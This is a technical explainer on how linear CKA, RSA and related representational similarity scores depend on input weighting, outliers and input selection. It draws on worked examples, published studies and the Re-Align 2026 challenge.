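In the eight-input example, linear CKA is 0.90 even though the networks disagree on half the inputs, because it adds up one term per input and some inputs carry far more weight than others.

### One term per input

Linear CKA is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the centered Gram matrices K and L, divided by ‖K‖‖L‖, and the sum can go row by row. Row i of K, written Kᵢ, lists the dot products of input i with every input in the set. The products in row i add up to the dot product of Kᵢ and Lᵢ, which equals ‖Kᵢ‖‖Lᵢ‖cᵢ, where cᵢ is the cosine between the two rows. Therefore

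CKA = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = ‖Kᵢ‖‖Lᵢ‖ / (‖K‖‖L‖).

The cosine cᵢ is 1 if input i has the same pattern of similarities to the rest of the set in both networks. Kolling and colleagues also use this cosine as a measure on its own. The weight wᵢ depends only on the size of the two rows, not on whether they agree.

| Inputs | Nonzero entries in each row | Row norm | Weight of each input | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
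| 1–4 | four entries of 3 or −3 | 6 | 36/160 = 0.225 | 1 |
| 5–8 | four entries of 1 or −1 | 2 | 4/160 = 0.025 | 0 |

CKA is 4 × 0.225 × 1 + 4 × 0.025 × 0 = 0.90, while the plain mean of the cosines is 0.5, because CKA weights each of the first four inputs nine times as much as each of the last four. If the activations of unit 1 were 3 and −3 instead of √3 and −√3, CKA would rise to 0.99 and the cosines would stay the same.

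An input's row has a large norm if the input lies far from the average representation, especially in a direction along which many other inputs also vary. Doubling the input's distance from the average in both networks roughly doubles its row norm in each, so its weight relative to the other inputs roughly quadruples. The weights add up to 1 only if the row norms in one network are proportional to those in the other. Otherwise they add up to less, so an input with a very large row norm in one network and an ordinary one in the other tends to lower the score.

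The weighting doesn't always matter this much. On the networks Kolling and colleagues tested, the plain mean of the cosines gave results similar to CKA. The gap between the two depends on how much the rows differ in size and on whether the large rows are the ones that agree.

### A few directions can decide the score

The same weighting appears when one describes the layers by their principal directions. Let uₖ be the positions of all inputs along the k-th direction of X, scaled to length 1, and let λₖ be the squared singular value, which is proportional to the variance. Let vₘ and μₘ be the same quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

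CKA = Σₖₘ λₖμₘ(uₖ · vₘ)² / (√Σₖλₖ² √Σₘμₘ²).

The squared dot product is 1 if the two directions arrange the inputs identically (or in mirror image) and 0 if they are uncorrelated. CKA multiplies it by the variance along each direction, while SVCCA weights all the directions it keeps equally.

CKA multiplies a shared direction's variance in one network by its variance in the other, so the direction counts by roughly the square of its variance. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on recordings from monkey brains. They replaced one principal direction, with variance λₖ, with random noise of the same variance and compared the altered data with the original. CKA fell by about λₖ²/Σλ². Normalized Bures similarity fell by λₖ/Σλ, the direction's share of the total variance. This score is based on *Procrustes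 alignment*, which finds the orthogonal transformation that brings one representation matrix as close as possible to another.

Suppose one direction in a layer holds half of the variance and ten others hold 5% each. Replacing one of the small directions with noise lowers CKA by 0.009 and the Bures score by 0.05. Replacing all ten would turn half of the variance into noise, but CKA would still be about 0.91, while the Bures score would fall to about 0.5.

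The small directions may contain the information an experimenter cares about. In another test, Cloos and colleagues started from random data and adjusted it step by step to maximize its similarity to neural recordings, including some from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a field of dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, a classifier was less accurate at identifying which of the two the monkey was attending to from the synthetic data than from the recordings. In the same dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not vice versa.

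RSA with Euclidean distances also depends on variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks that each learned two features of varying difficulty. The hard feature was whether the sum of several inputs was odd or even. Two networks that computed this function on different sets of inputs had a lower RSA score with each other than either had with a network that computed only simple linear features.

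### Category averages and differences within categories

When a set of inputs spans several categories, the directions of largest variance in their representations often separate the categories. The centered representation matrix X equals M + W, where each input's row in M is the average representation of its category and its row in W is its deviation from that average. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* uses this split to explain why varied images inflate CKA, and then to choose images, all of dogs, that lower it.

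The eight inputs already have this structure. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are cats, 3 and 4 are trucks, and 5 to 8 are chairs. The category averages are √3, −√3 and 0 on unit 1, and all zero on unit 2. Unit 1 therefore contains only category averages, and unit 2 contains only deviations from them. Both networks place the three categories identically but differ in which chairs they represent as similar. The entire 0.90 score comes from the categories, and CKA on the four chairs alone would be 0.

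In general, the deviations within each category add up to zero, so the cross terms between averages and deviations vanish from YᵀX. This leaves

YᵀX = M_YᵀM_X + W_YᵀW_X.

The first term tends to dominate because the category averages occupy few directions. Ten averages around a common mean span at most nine directions, while the differences between individual images can spread over hundreds. Suppose half of a layer's variance lies in nine category directions and the other half in 500 directions at right angles to them, spread evenly within each group. Each category direction then has 5.6% of the variance, and each of the others has 0.1%. The squared shares add up to 0.028 for the categories and 0.0005 for the rest. If two such networks agreed perfectly on the category averages and not at all within categories, CKA would be about 0.98, even though half of the variance in each network would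 have no counterpart in the other.

Training a classifier strengthens this effect. In *neural collapse*, as *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) defines it, the variation within each class in the last layer vanishes as training proceeds. Complete collapse requires training long after the network stops making errors on its training data, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the trend appears earlier and across many architectures. Kornblith and colleagues found a related pattern in two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different starting weights. In the 64-unit layer before the output, the networks shared about ten directions, which is the number of classes in the dataset. A high CKA score near the output of two classifiers may therefore reflect little more than agreement on the labels.

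The same problem arises with text. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, used RSA to compare a language model's representations of 28 Reddit communities with an expert table of symptoms. Seventeen communities concerned mental health, and the other eleven, on subjects such as jokes and personal finance, had no symptoms in the table. Merely separating the two groups could therefore raise a model's score. When Zhu and colleagues analysed only the mental-health communities, they still found measurable agreement with the experts.

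### A small group of images behind a high score

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) described large image classifiers in which long runs of consecutive layers all had high CKA with one another. In a chart of the scores for every pair of layers, each run appeared as a bright square, or "block structure". Removing the first principal direction from each layer largely erased the square.

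In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced this direction to a small group of images. They trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, and measured where each test image lay along the first principal direction of layers inside the block. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network, these *dominant datapoints* all had blue backgrounds, but in another with the same architecture but a different random seed, they had white ones. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the blue photographs they came from, while plain white images did not.

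When Nguyen and colleagues then left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, the block structure disappeared in all three training runs of a 164-layer network. In one run, leaving out 1% (about 100 of the 10,000 test images) was enough, so the remaining 99% gave no evidence that these layers were nearly the same.

Dominant images can also lower a score. If one direction holds nearly all the variance in each of two layers, CKA is approximately the squared cosine between those two directions. Layers inside one network share their dominant images, so their CKA is close to 1. Networks from different seeds often have different dominant images, and CKA between their blocks was low.

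Nguyen and colleagues studied networks that were large for their training sets. They found no dominant images in networks without block structure. Varying the colours of the training images weakened the block structure. Penalising a layer's first principal component when it accounted for more than 20% of the variance removed the block structure without reducing accuracy.

Language models have a related problem with individual tokens, the words or word fragments they process. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging activations over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs. One token near the start had activations so large that it determined the average. The study excluded the first position to avoid this. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares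 a model's activations on clean and altered text, removes the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA. This is reasonable when both matrices come from the same model, because they have the same units. For two different models, it would make the score depend on how each model's activity is spread over its units, which is not supposed to affect CKA.

### Moving points without changing the function

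How far can a few inputs move the score? Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, answered this for a simple change. They took a set of representations, made a copy, and moved some of the points in the copy by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the gap between moved and unmoved points swamps every other difference in the copy, and linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

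ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √d.

Here ρ is the share of inputs that do not move, m is their average representation in the centered original, and s is the average squared length of all the representations. The last factor uses the participation ratio d = (Σλ)²/Σλ², an effective number of directions. It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and p if the variance is spread equally over p directions.

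The formula also covers a single outlier. Because centering removes any shift common to all points, moving one input away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it, so ρ is 1/n. If input 1 of network X moves far away in the copy, the score falls from 1 toward a limit of 1/7 × 3/2 × √1.6 = 0.27, even though the other seven inputs keep all their distances from one another. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 0.0001.

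If the same input moves far away from the others in *both* networks, CKA instead tends to 1 however the networks arrange the other seven, because both Gram matrices then mainly reflect the gap between this input and the rest. The row cosines also tend to 1, because the outlier shifts the average towards itself and this shift dominates every row. Scoring inputs separately therefore doesn't protect against an extreme outlier that both networks share.

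Davari and colleagues also tested less extreme shifts. They drew 10,000 random points from each of two neighbouring 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, although the points within each cube had not moved relative to one another. They then took a small CIFAR-10 network's representations of 10,000 images from just before its output. A linear classifier could identify the class from these representations about 91% of the time. When they moved all the representations of one class without crossing any of the classifier's boundaries, CKA dropped to nearly 0 while the classifier remained more than 90% accurate. Moving a single image's representation could also make CKA collapse, but it had to move much farther.

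In another experiment, they continued training a network to keep its outputs the same while changing the CKA scores between its layers.

| Target for the CKA scores | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| Raise the score between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| Raise all scores between layers | 85.5% |
| Lower all scores between layers | 85.4% |

They could even make the chart of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping accuracy at or above 85.3%. In the network trained to raise all its scores, some images of one class had moved far away from all the others. This is the kind of shift that the theorem describes, though the training objective did not specify it.

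One can also change the score without any training. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can make linear CKA tend to zero between networks that compute exactly the same function. In the example with eight inputs, replacing unit 2 of network X with a hundred copies of itself would lower CKA from 0.90 to 0.03, just as multiplying the unit by ten did. Dividing the copies' outgoing weights by a hundred would leave the output unchanged. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) similarly derives that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA to at most the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions of the clean representation and P is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.1.

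These results show that CKA can fail to reflect similarity in function, but they don't show how often this happens. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they tested may not occur in many applications. They are most concerned about models whose training is unknown, such as those downloaded from the internet. Moving a class far away also changes the geometry of the representation, so a low score is misleading only as a measure of function. The dominant images are better evidence of a problem in ordinary use because they arose in normal training.

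### The case for weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues weighted directions by variance on purpose. They based this choice on how gradient descent learns and on the similarity of the largest directions across random seeds. They add that distances between inputs, which depend mostly on these directions, have been useful in practice. Style transfer, for example, uses distances between a network's activations to redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. A score that ignored variance would also give two networks that share only their largest directions the same value as two that share only their smallest, which few researchers would want if the smallest directions are mostly noise.

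Linear CKA's success at matching layers supports this argument, but a later finding limits it. In the large networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the biggest direction was not consistent across seeds.

*Representation biases* (2025) describes networks trained to report an easy and a hard feature of the same input. The output layer used both features in the same way, but in the layer before it the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. CKA squares these variances, so the tenfold difference between the features becomes a hundredfold difference in their weight in the score. Variance may therefore predict which directions training will reproduce without reliably showing which ones the network uses.

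### Limiting the influence of any one input

Switching to an RBF kernel doesn't necessarily help. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) cites a theorem that CKA with this kernel approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows. A narrow kernel withstood the test with the two cubes but did worse than wider ones in the layer-matching test. Nguyen and colleagues also found that every kernel they tried was sensitive to dominant images.

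In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) ignore the size of distances. Their triplet index is the share of comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C" that have the same answer in both networks. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 if ties are rare. An outlier can affect only the triplets that include it, however far away it is. Soares and colleagues prove a bound that would limit the change in the index to 0.06 if 20 of 1,000 inputs changed in any way.

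The manifold-based method of Islam and colleagues keeps some information about distance. For each input, it gives a nonzero similarity only to the nearest neighbours, and it scales these values so that every row of the matrix has the same sum. This prevents an outlier from having a row of very large values. In a test modelled on the two cubes, the score levelled off as the cubes moved apart, while CKA was low. The block structure also disappeared for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. On the *ReSi* benchmark, the method had the best average rank for image networks, but CKA was clearly best for language models, so reducing the influence of large distances does not improve every comparison.

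## Choosing the inputs on which networks are compared

One can change the inputs instead of the similarity measure. In the eight-input example, linear CKA between the same networks falls from 0.90 to 0 when they are compared only on inputs 5 to 8. A 2026 competition tested how much the choice of inputs can change the score for real networks.

### The Re-Align Challenge

Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment at the machine learning conference ICLR, ran a challenge with two tracks. The organisers listed 141 vision models and specified which layer of each to use. In the model track, contestants picked the 20 models they expected to have the highest mean pairwise CKA on a fixed set of held-out images. In the image track, they picked 1,000 images to minimise the models' mean pairwise CKA, and their score was one minus that mean. The images had to come from ObjectNet, which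 shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, or from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Re-Align received seven submissions, with 81 attempts at the model track and 90 at the image track, and accepted five of the contestants' reports on their methods.

The leading image entry was *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*. Varied images would have raised CKA, because all the models are competent ImageNet classifiers and agree about broad categories. The entrants therefore used only dogs and their wild relatives, and searched for a suitable set in six steps:

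1. They took the photographs of 118 dog breeds and 7 wild canids from ImageNet's validation set, 6,250 in all.
2. They ran 25 models on every photograph. These "proxy" models covered the main architectures and a range of image resolutions, and stood in for the full list.
3. They scored each photograph by how much the proxies' representations of it diverged, and kept the top 5,000.
4. They started the selection with the 200 highest-scoring photographs and kept adding whichever photograph lowered the proxies' mean CKA the most, until they had 1,000.
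5. They improved the selection by simulated annealing, a search that proposes one swap at a time and sometimes accepts a swap that makes things worse, so as not to get stuck. One round took 200,000 steps.
6. They finished with a search that accepted only swaps that lowered CKA.

The entrants submitted the result of one round of annealing instead of the planned three because their computing jobs kept being interrupted. Their entry scored 0.5544, a mean CKA of about 0.45, and ranked first on 26 February 2026. The entry in 72nd place scored 0.393, a mean CKA of 0.61. Both scores came from the same pool of models, so the difference was due to the images.

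An earlier version of the entry used 11 proxies, all at the same resolution, and reached a mean CKA of 0.416 on them, lower than the later version's 0.441. In the real evaluation, however, it scored 0.453, slightly worse than the later version's 0.446, because the search had partly found images that split those 11 models in particular. Anyone who selects images to make networks disagree should therefore measure the disagreement on networks that were not used in the selection.

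It is less clear how much of the result is due to the dogs, because the entry gives no score for 1,000 random dog photographs or for the same search over photographs of everything. Restricting the search to dogs also doesn't remove all the categories, because ImageNet labels every breed separately. Models trained on those labels have learned to tell a beagle from a pug, and agreement on breeds may account for part of the remaining 0.45. The entry attributes the disagreement to architecture. On this account, convolutional networks, which apply small filters at each position in an image, arrange dogs by texture and background, while vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from anywhere in the image, arrange them by pose and outline. This explanation draws on earlier research, and the entry did not test it on the selected photographs.

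Re-Align's *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection* (2026) scored images individually rather than by category. It used 20 models with very little in common (a mean CKA of 0.087) and reduced each model's activations to its leading 16, 32 or 64 principal directions. An image scored highly if the models' coordinates for it pointed in different directions, especially for pairs of models with relatively high CKA. The three resulting rankings hardly agreed, with rank correlations of about 0.15 at most. The entry takes this as a sign that each version captures something different, but the rankings may mostly reflect arbitrary axes. The entry computes the principal directions separately for each model, so the third direction in one model need not correspond to the third in another, and the sign of each direction is arbitrary. The same problem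 put the two cats at right angles in the first example.

### Architecture family or low capacity

The model track instead raised the question of why some networks look more alike than others. There are about 10²⁴ ways to choose 20 models from 141, too many to check, so contestants computed CKA for every pair on their own images and searched for a group with high scores.

*Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the leading Re-Align entry, used a search that selected lightweight, mostly convolutional networks from many families, including DenseNet, VGG, RegNet and GhostNet. This set scored 0.7587, compared with 0.5557 for the organisers' baseline. The entrants had expected vision transformers to form the tightest group because they all share the attention mechanism. They concluded that limited capacity forces small networks into similar solutions, while larger networks have room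 to diverge.

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), which presents the winning entries from both tracks together, extends this argument. Low-capacity models have no room for representations of their own, so they rely on the signal that any competent classifier produces, and CKA on a broad set of images gives them a high score for it. On this reading, that score is evidence of shared competence at the task more than of shared representation.

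*Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, a Re-Align entry, attributes high alignment to similar architectures. Its best set scored 0.7294 and consisted mainly of convolutional networks that blur their activations before downsampling them, along with some hybrids that add attention. The entrants also submitted three other sets and reported CKA on 500 images from each of two public datasets, Imagenette (ten easily separated classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes of very small images).

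| Set of 20 models | Imagenette | CIFAR-100 | Challenge images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and attention models, selected on Imagenette | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformers, selected by hand | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Attention models and hybrids, selected on both datasets | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mainly blurring convolutional models | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The search picked the set in the first row for its high CKA on Imagenette, so its CKA was likely to drop somewhat on any other images. The entrants take the drop as evidence that convolutional and attention models agree on ten coarse classes and diverge on a thousand fine ones, and they may be right. The hand-picked transformers are a cleaner case because no search had tuned them to either dataset, and their CKA still ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 depending on the images.

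The evidence for family resemblance is weak because the mixed set scored only 0.01 to 0.02 below the two attention sets, and there were only four sets. The best-scoring set also spans several families, so "homogeneous" describes it only loosely.

The case for low capacity has problems too. The winning team never submitted its transformer-only set because the set's CKA scores on the team's own images were 0.49 and 0.39, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for the small networks. But in the table, the CKA of transformers rose from 0.59 on CIFAR-100 to 0.70 on the challenge images, so stand-in images can greatly underrate them. The real gap between small convolutional networks and transformers may therefore be nearer 0.06 than 0.25. The team also submitted a set of larger convolutional networks from the ResNet family, which scored 0.7363, only 0.02 below the small ones. In these results, convolutional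 sets consistently scored above attention sets, and small size added little. A better test would compare small and large transformers, and small and large convolutional networks, at similar accuracy. Measuring the winning 20 models on dogs alone could also test the claim in *Dogs aren’t Cars* that the agreement is only about categories.

### How far a result carries over to other images

Neither explanation involves what the networks learned to do. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compares 64 vision models, grouped by training objective, on 23 datasets that include everyday photographs, medical scans and textures. Supervised models learn to predict labels, image-text models learn to match pictures with captions, and self-supervised models learn from pictures alone, for example by recognising two views of the same picture.

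For each dataset, Ciernik and colleagues computed linear CKA between every two models, which gives 2,016 values. They then correlated these values between every two datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other, even if all the values are lower on the other.

The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. At that average, similarity on one dataset accounts for about 57% of the variation in similarity on another. The ranking of model pairs therefore carries over fairly well, but the scores do not. Scores varied most for pairs with middling average similarity, while pairs that were very similar or very dissimilar on average tended to stay that way. RSA and CKA with a narrow RBF kernel gave similar results, so the variation isn't peculiar to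 linear CKA.

Similarities between networks measured on aircraft photographs or medical images had little relation to those measured on most other datasets. Similarities on ImageNet also agreed less well with those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than one might expect, given that all three are general collections of photographs. This may partly explain why contestants' proxy scores did not match the real ones.

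Training objective affected how consistent similarities were across datasets more than architecture or model size did. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent, and similarities between supervised and image-text models were the least. However, image-text models had the most similar representations on individual datasets, while self-supervised models differed more from each other, but in much the same way on each dataset. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features generalise poorly to pictures without those categories.

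The grouping has a confound, because objective and training data overlap. Only image-text models were trained on the largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet, was supervised. Ciernik and colleagues also took activations from different kinds of layer, and mention that those of the self-supervised models may lie further from the task the model was trained for. The result is still a problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that networks converge on one shared representation as they improve. Many pairs of models were accurate but dissimilar on ImageNet, while accurate models tended to be similar on single-domain datasets, such as flowers. The researchers conclude that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

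### Inputs designed to separate networks

Researchers who suspect how two kinds of network differ can build inputs around that difference. Convolution is local and attention is not, so Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Let's disagree to agree*, drew pictures of squares at random distances from each other and computed CKA between 200 models, half convolutional and half attention-based. The scores divided the models clearly by type on these pictures, but much less so on ImageNet photographs. A researcher with only the ImageNet scores could have concluded that the choice between convolution and attention hardly affects the representation.

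Designing pictures by hand requires a hypothesis for each difference, so Cheung and colleagues also searched existing photographs for disagreement. They used 1,355 models and compared the classes that the models predicted, not their representations. For an image that n models classify, with Tⱼ of them choosing class j, agreement is

p = (Σⱼ Tⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

The value p is the chance that two models picked at random give the same answer. If six of ten models answer "dog" and four answer "wolf", p is (36 + 16 − 10)/90 = 0.47. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the method also works on unlabeled photographs.

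Cheung and colleagues then selected the 1,000 images in ImageNet's validation set on which the models agreed least, about 2% of the set, and did the same for ObjectNet. Choosing images this way guarantees low overall agreement, so grouping the models by accuracy was more informative. Accurate models must agree more often because they often give the one right answer, but even among models of similar accuracy, agreement was lower on the selected images than on the full set. Some ObjectNet images divided the models at every level of accuracy. Such images can distinguish models that look interchangeable on average, but some may be ambiguous or badly photographed, and disagreement about those would reveal little about how the models work.

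### When different features give the same geometry

A set of inputs can also make two networks look alike when they respond to different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the *mimic effect*. Suppose one system represents objects only by how shiny they are and another only by their shape. If the shiny objects in the set are round and the dull ones are not, the two systems will produce similar dissimilarity matrices, and RSA will give them a high score.

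The simplest demonstration by Dujmović and colleagues uses points in a plane. One system compares two points by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. In one dataset, the points form two clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.25, so both systems separate the clusters and their similarity matrices are highly correlated. In another dataset, the clusters are centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres are still 9.9 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the cosine is 1. Only the system that uses distance separates the clusters clearly, and the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the dataset the *modulation effect*.

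They then tried it with image classifiers. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and measured the distances between its representations of the ten categories. They then trained other networks on the same images with a single pixel added, whose position revealed the category. In one condition, they arranged the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the first network's distances between categories. In the other two, the correlation was near zero or negative.

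The networks trained with the extra pixel relied on it entirely, classifying images perfectly with it and no better than chance without it, while the normal network ignored it. On images with the pixel, RSA scores between networks in the matched condition and the normal network were still close to those between two normally trained networks. Scores in the other two conditions were much lower. On images without the pixel, scores were low in all three conditions. The test set favoured a strong effect because it had only 50 images, the five most typical of each category, leaving little to compare besides the category averages.

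Two further experiments used brain data. In the first, Dujmović and colleagues compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, using 3,200 images in eight categories. They replaced the pixel with a 5-by-5-pixel patch, positioned to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' recordings. Networks that relied on the patch matched the brain data as well as networks trained on natural images did. The supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between the two (p = 0.38). The second experiment used human brain scans and the 92 pictures from the 2008 comparison of monkeys and humans. The researchers put the pixels for related categories near each other, with faces close to faces and living things away from objects, but didn't fit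 the positions to brain data. The resulting scores did not differ significantly from those of networks trained on natural images (p = 0.65), while random positions gave significantly lower scores.

The human experiment is more worrying, because many features of natural images follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so a network that used only texture could match a brain that used shape. But the brain experiments have a weakness that the comparison between networks doesn't, which is that the monkeys and humans had seen the original pictures, without the patch or pixel. When the networks received those pictures, their RSA scores with the brain data were low. The high scores therefore required showing the networks a cue that the brains had never received, which a standard comparison would not do.

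Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such confounds explain any published result. A later workshop version, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that the datasets in use probably contain them. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) provide some evidence. They studied the same macaque data but measured how well a network's activations predict the recorded neurons, and found that a good part of the networks' success came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects. No direct rebuttal appears to have been published. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* cites the work in support of its own finding that RSA can fail to reflect what networks compute.

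Dujmović and colleagues discuss one possible reply, that a representation is simply a set of similarities. Two systems with the same dissimilarity matrix would then represent the inputs alike by definition, whatever features they use. This removes the mimic effect as an objection but leaves the modulation effect, because the same two systems can still match on one set of inputs and not on another. Accepting this definition also means giving up on questions many researchers are asking, such as whether a network recognises objects by shape as people do.

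### Matching the inputs to the question

The right inputs depend on what a high score is meant to show. Images of many kinds of object are suitable for testing whether two networks have learned the same broad categories, and the strong influence of category averages is then no longer a flaw. A test of whether the networks distinguish individual dogs in the same way should use only images of dogs, and perhaps of only one breed if the training included breed labels. A hospital that wants to replace one model with another should compare them on its own scans, since similarities on everyday photographs may carry over poorly.

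Comparing which features two networks use requires inputs that separate those features. For shape and texture, the set would need some objects that share a shape but differ in texture and others that share a texture but differ in shape. Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled changes of this kind, along with testing on a wider range of datasets. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* found that when the inputs are symmetric, ordinary training can also make a network's similarity matrix drift without changing the network's function. Comparing a network with a later copy of itself would show how much of a low score such drift could explain.

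Dog photographs selected for disagreement show how low mean CKA can go for a particular group of models, but they provide little evidence about how those models compare on typical dog photographs. Selecting images for agreement, as Hosseini and colleagues also do, narrows what the score measures in the same way, so a report of the score should include how the images were chosen.

Using a random sample of ImageNet still involves a choice of inputs. Its validation set has 50 photographs of each class, and 118 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so about one photograph in eight would show a dog. Comparing networks on such a sample weights dog breeds and broader categories in proportions that ImageNet's creators chose for their own purposes. A narrower set would give different weights, and neither result would be the networks' true similarity.

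## Scoring agreement one input at a time

Even a narrow set of inputs gets only one score, so finding out which photographs or sentences the networks agree on requires comparing individual inputs. An input's activations in one network can't be compared directly with its activations in another, because the units don't correspond. One solution is to describe each input by its similarities to the other inputs, as RSA and linear CKA do. Another is to rotate the networks' activations until their axes match as closely as possible, then compare them. Both rely on other inputs, either as points of comparison or to find the rotation, so an input's score always depends partly on which other inputs are used.

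### Comparing rows of the similarity matrices

Pointwise Normalized Kernel Alignment (PNKA), the measure that Kolling and colleagues proposed, is the row cosine from the breakdown of linear CKA, used as a score in its own right. With K and L again standing for the centered Gram matrices of the two networks, the score for input i is

PNKA(i) = Kᵢ · Lᵢ / (‖Kᵢ‖ ‖Lᵢ‖).

In the eight-input example, PNKA is 1 for inputs 1 to 4 and 0 for inputs 5 to 8.

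PNKA has the same invariances as linear CKA: it ignores rotation and overall scale, but not the stretching of a single direction.

The two matrices can also come from one model before and after a change. Kolling and colleagues compared word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) before and after a procedure meant to reduce gender bias. They also compared a layer with and without one of its units. The inputs with the lowest scores are the ones the change affected most. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling et al., 2025) recommends such scores for fairness audits.

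PNKA is meant to capture whether an input has the same neighbours in both networks. To check this, Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each test image, they found the k nearest neighbours in each network and computed the fraction that appeared in both lists. Images with higher PNKA had more neighbours in common between the two networks, for three architectures, two datasets and values of k up to 20% of the images. The cosine between an image's raw activations in the two networks showed no such relation.

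PNKA can be high even when an input's nearest neighbours differ between the two networks, because it doesn't count neighbours. Suppose that in both networks unit 1 is 3 for inputs 1 to 4 and −3 for inputs 5 to 8. Within each group of four, unit 2 is 1, 1, −1, −1 in network X and 1, −1, 1, −1 in network Y. Input 1 then coincides with input 2 in X and with input 3 in Y, and every other input also has a different nearest neighbour in the two networks. But input 1's dot products with the eight inputs are (10, 10, 8, 8, −8, −8, −10, −10) in X and (10, 8, 10, 8, −8, −10, −8, −10) in Y, and the cosine between these rows is 0.99. The gap between the two groups produces most of each dot product, so it dominates the score. Each input's three nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

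The score also depends on which other inputs are in the set. In the original example, removing inputs 3 and 4 shifts the average of unit 1 from 0 to 0.58. After centering again, inputs 5 to 8 all have −0.58 on unit 1. This gives them something in common in both networks, so their PNKA rises from 0 to 0.25, even though neither network's activations for these inputs have changed.

The diagonal of the Gram matrix has a smaller effect. Each row includes the input's dot product with itself, which is never negative, so this entry can only add to the numerator. Without it, inputs 5 to 8 would score −1/3 in the original example instead of 0. RSA drops the diagonal for a similar reason, but PNKA keeps it.

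### Swapping inputs in and out of a set

Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for whole sets of inputs on which a *model pool*, the group of networks whose agreement one is measuring, agrees or disagrees. For a set S, agreement is

A(S) = the mean of r(d_p, d_q) over all pairs of networks p and q,

where d_p lists the distances between the inputs in S for network p, and r is the correlation between two such lists. This is the average RSA score of the pool on that set.

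The search starts with a set of the desired size, swaps one of its inputs for one outside it, and keeps the swap if A(S) rises. It ends when no swap raises A(S). To find a set with low agreement, the search keeps swaps that lower A(S) instead. The image track of the Re-Align Challenge led to a similar search that minimises CKA.

Choosing 200 inputs out of 1,000 allows 200 × 800 = 160,000 possible exchanges at each step of the search. Each exchange replaces only 199 of the 19,900 distances, so the others don't need recomputing. The search can stop at a set that no single exchange improves, even though a better one exists. Running it from several starting sets reduces this risk.

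Here is one possible search for a set of four in the eight-input example, using squared Euclidean distances and the Pearson correlation.

| Step | Set | Correlation between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 6, 7, 8 | −0.5 |
| Exchange 6 for 1 | 1, 5, 7, 8 | −0.2 |
| Exchange 7 for 3 | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 1.0 |

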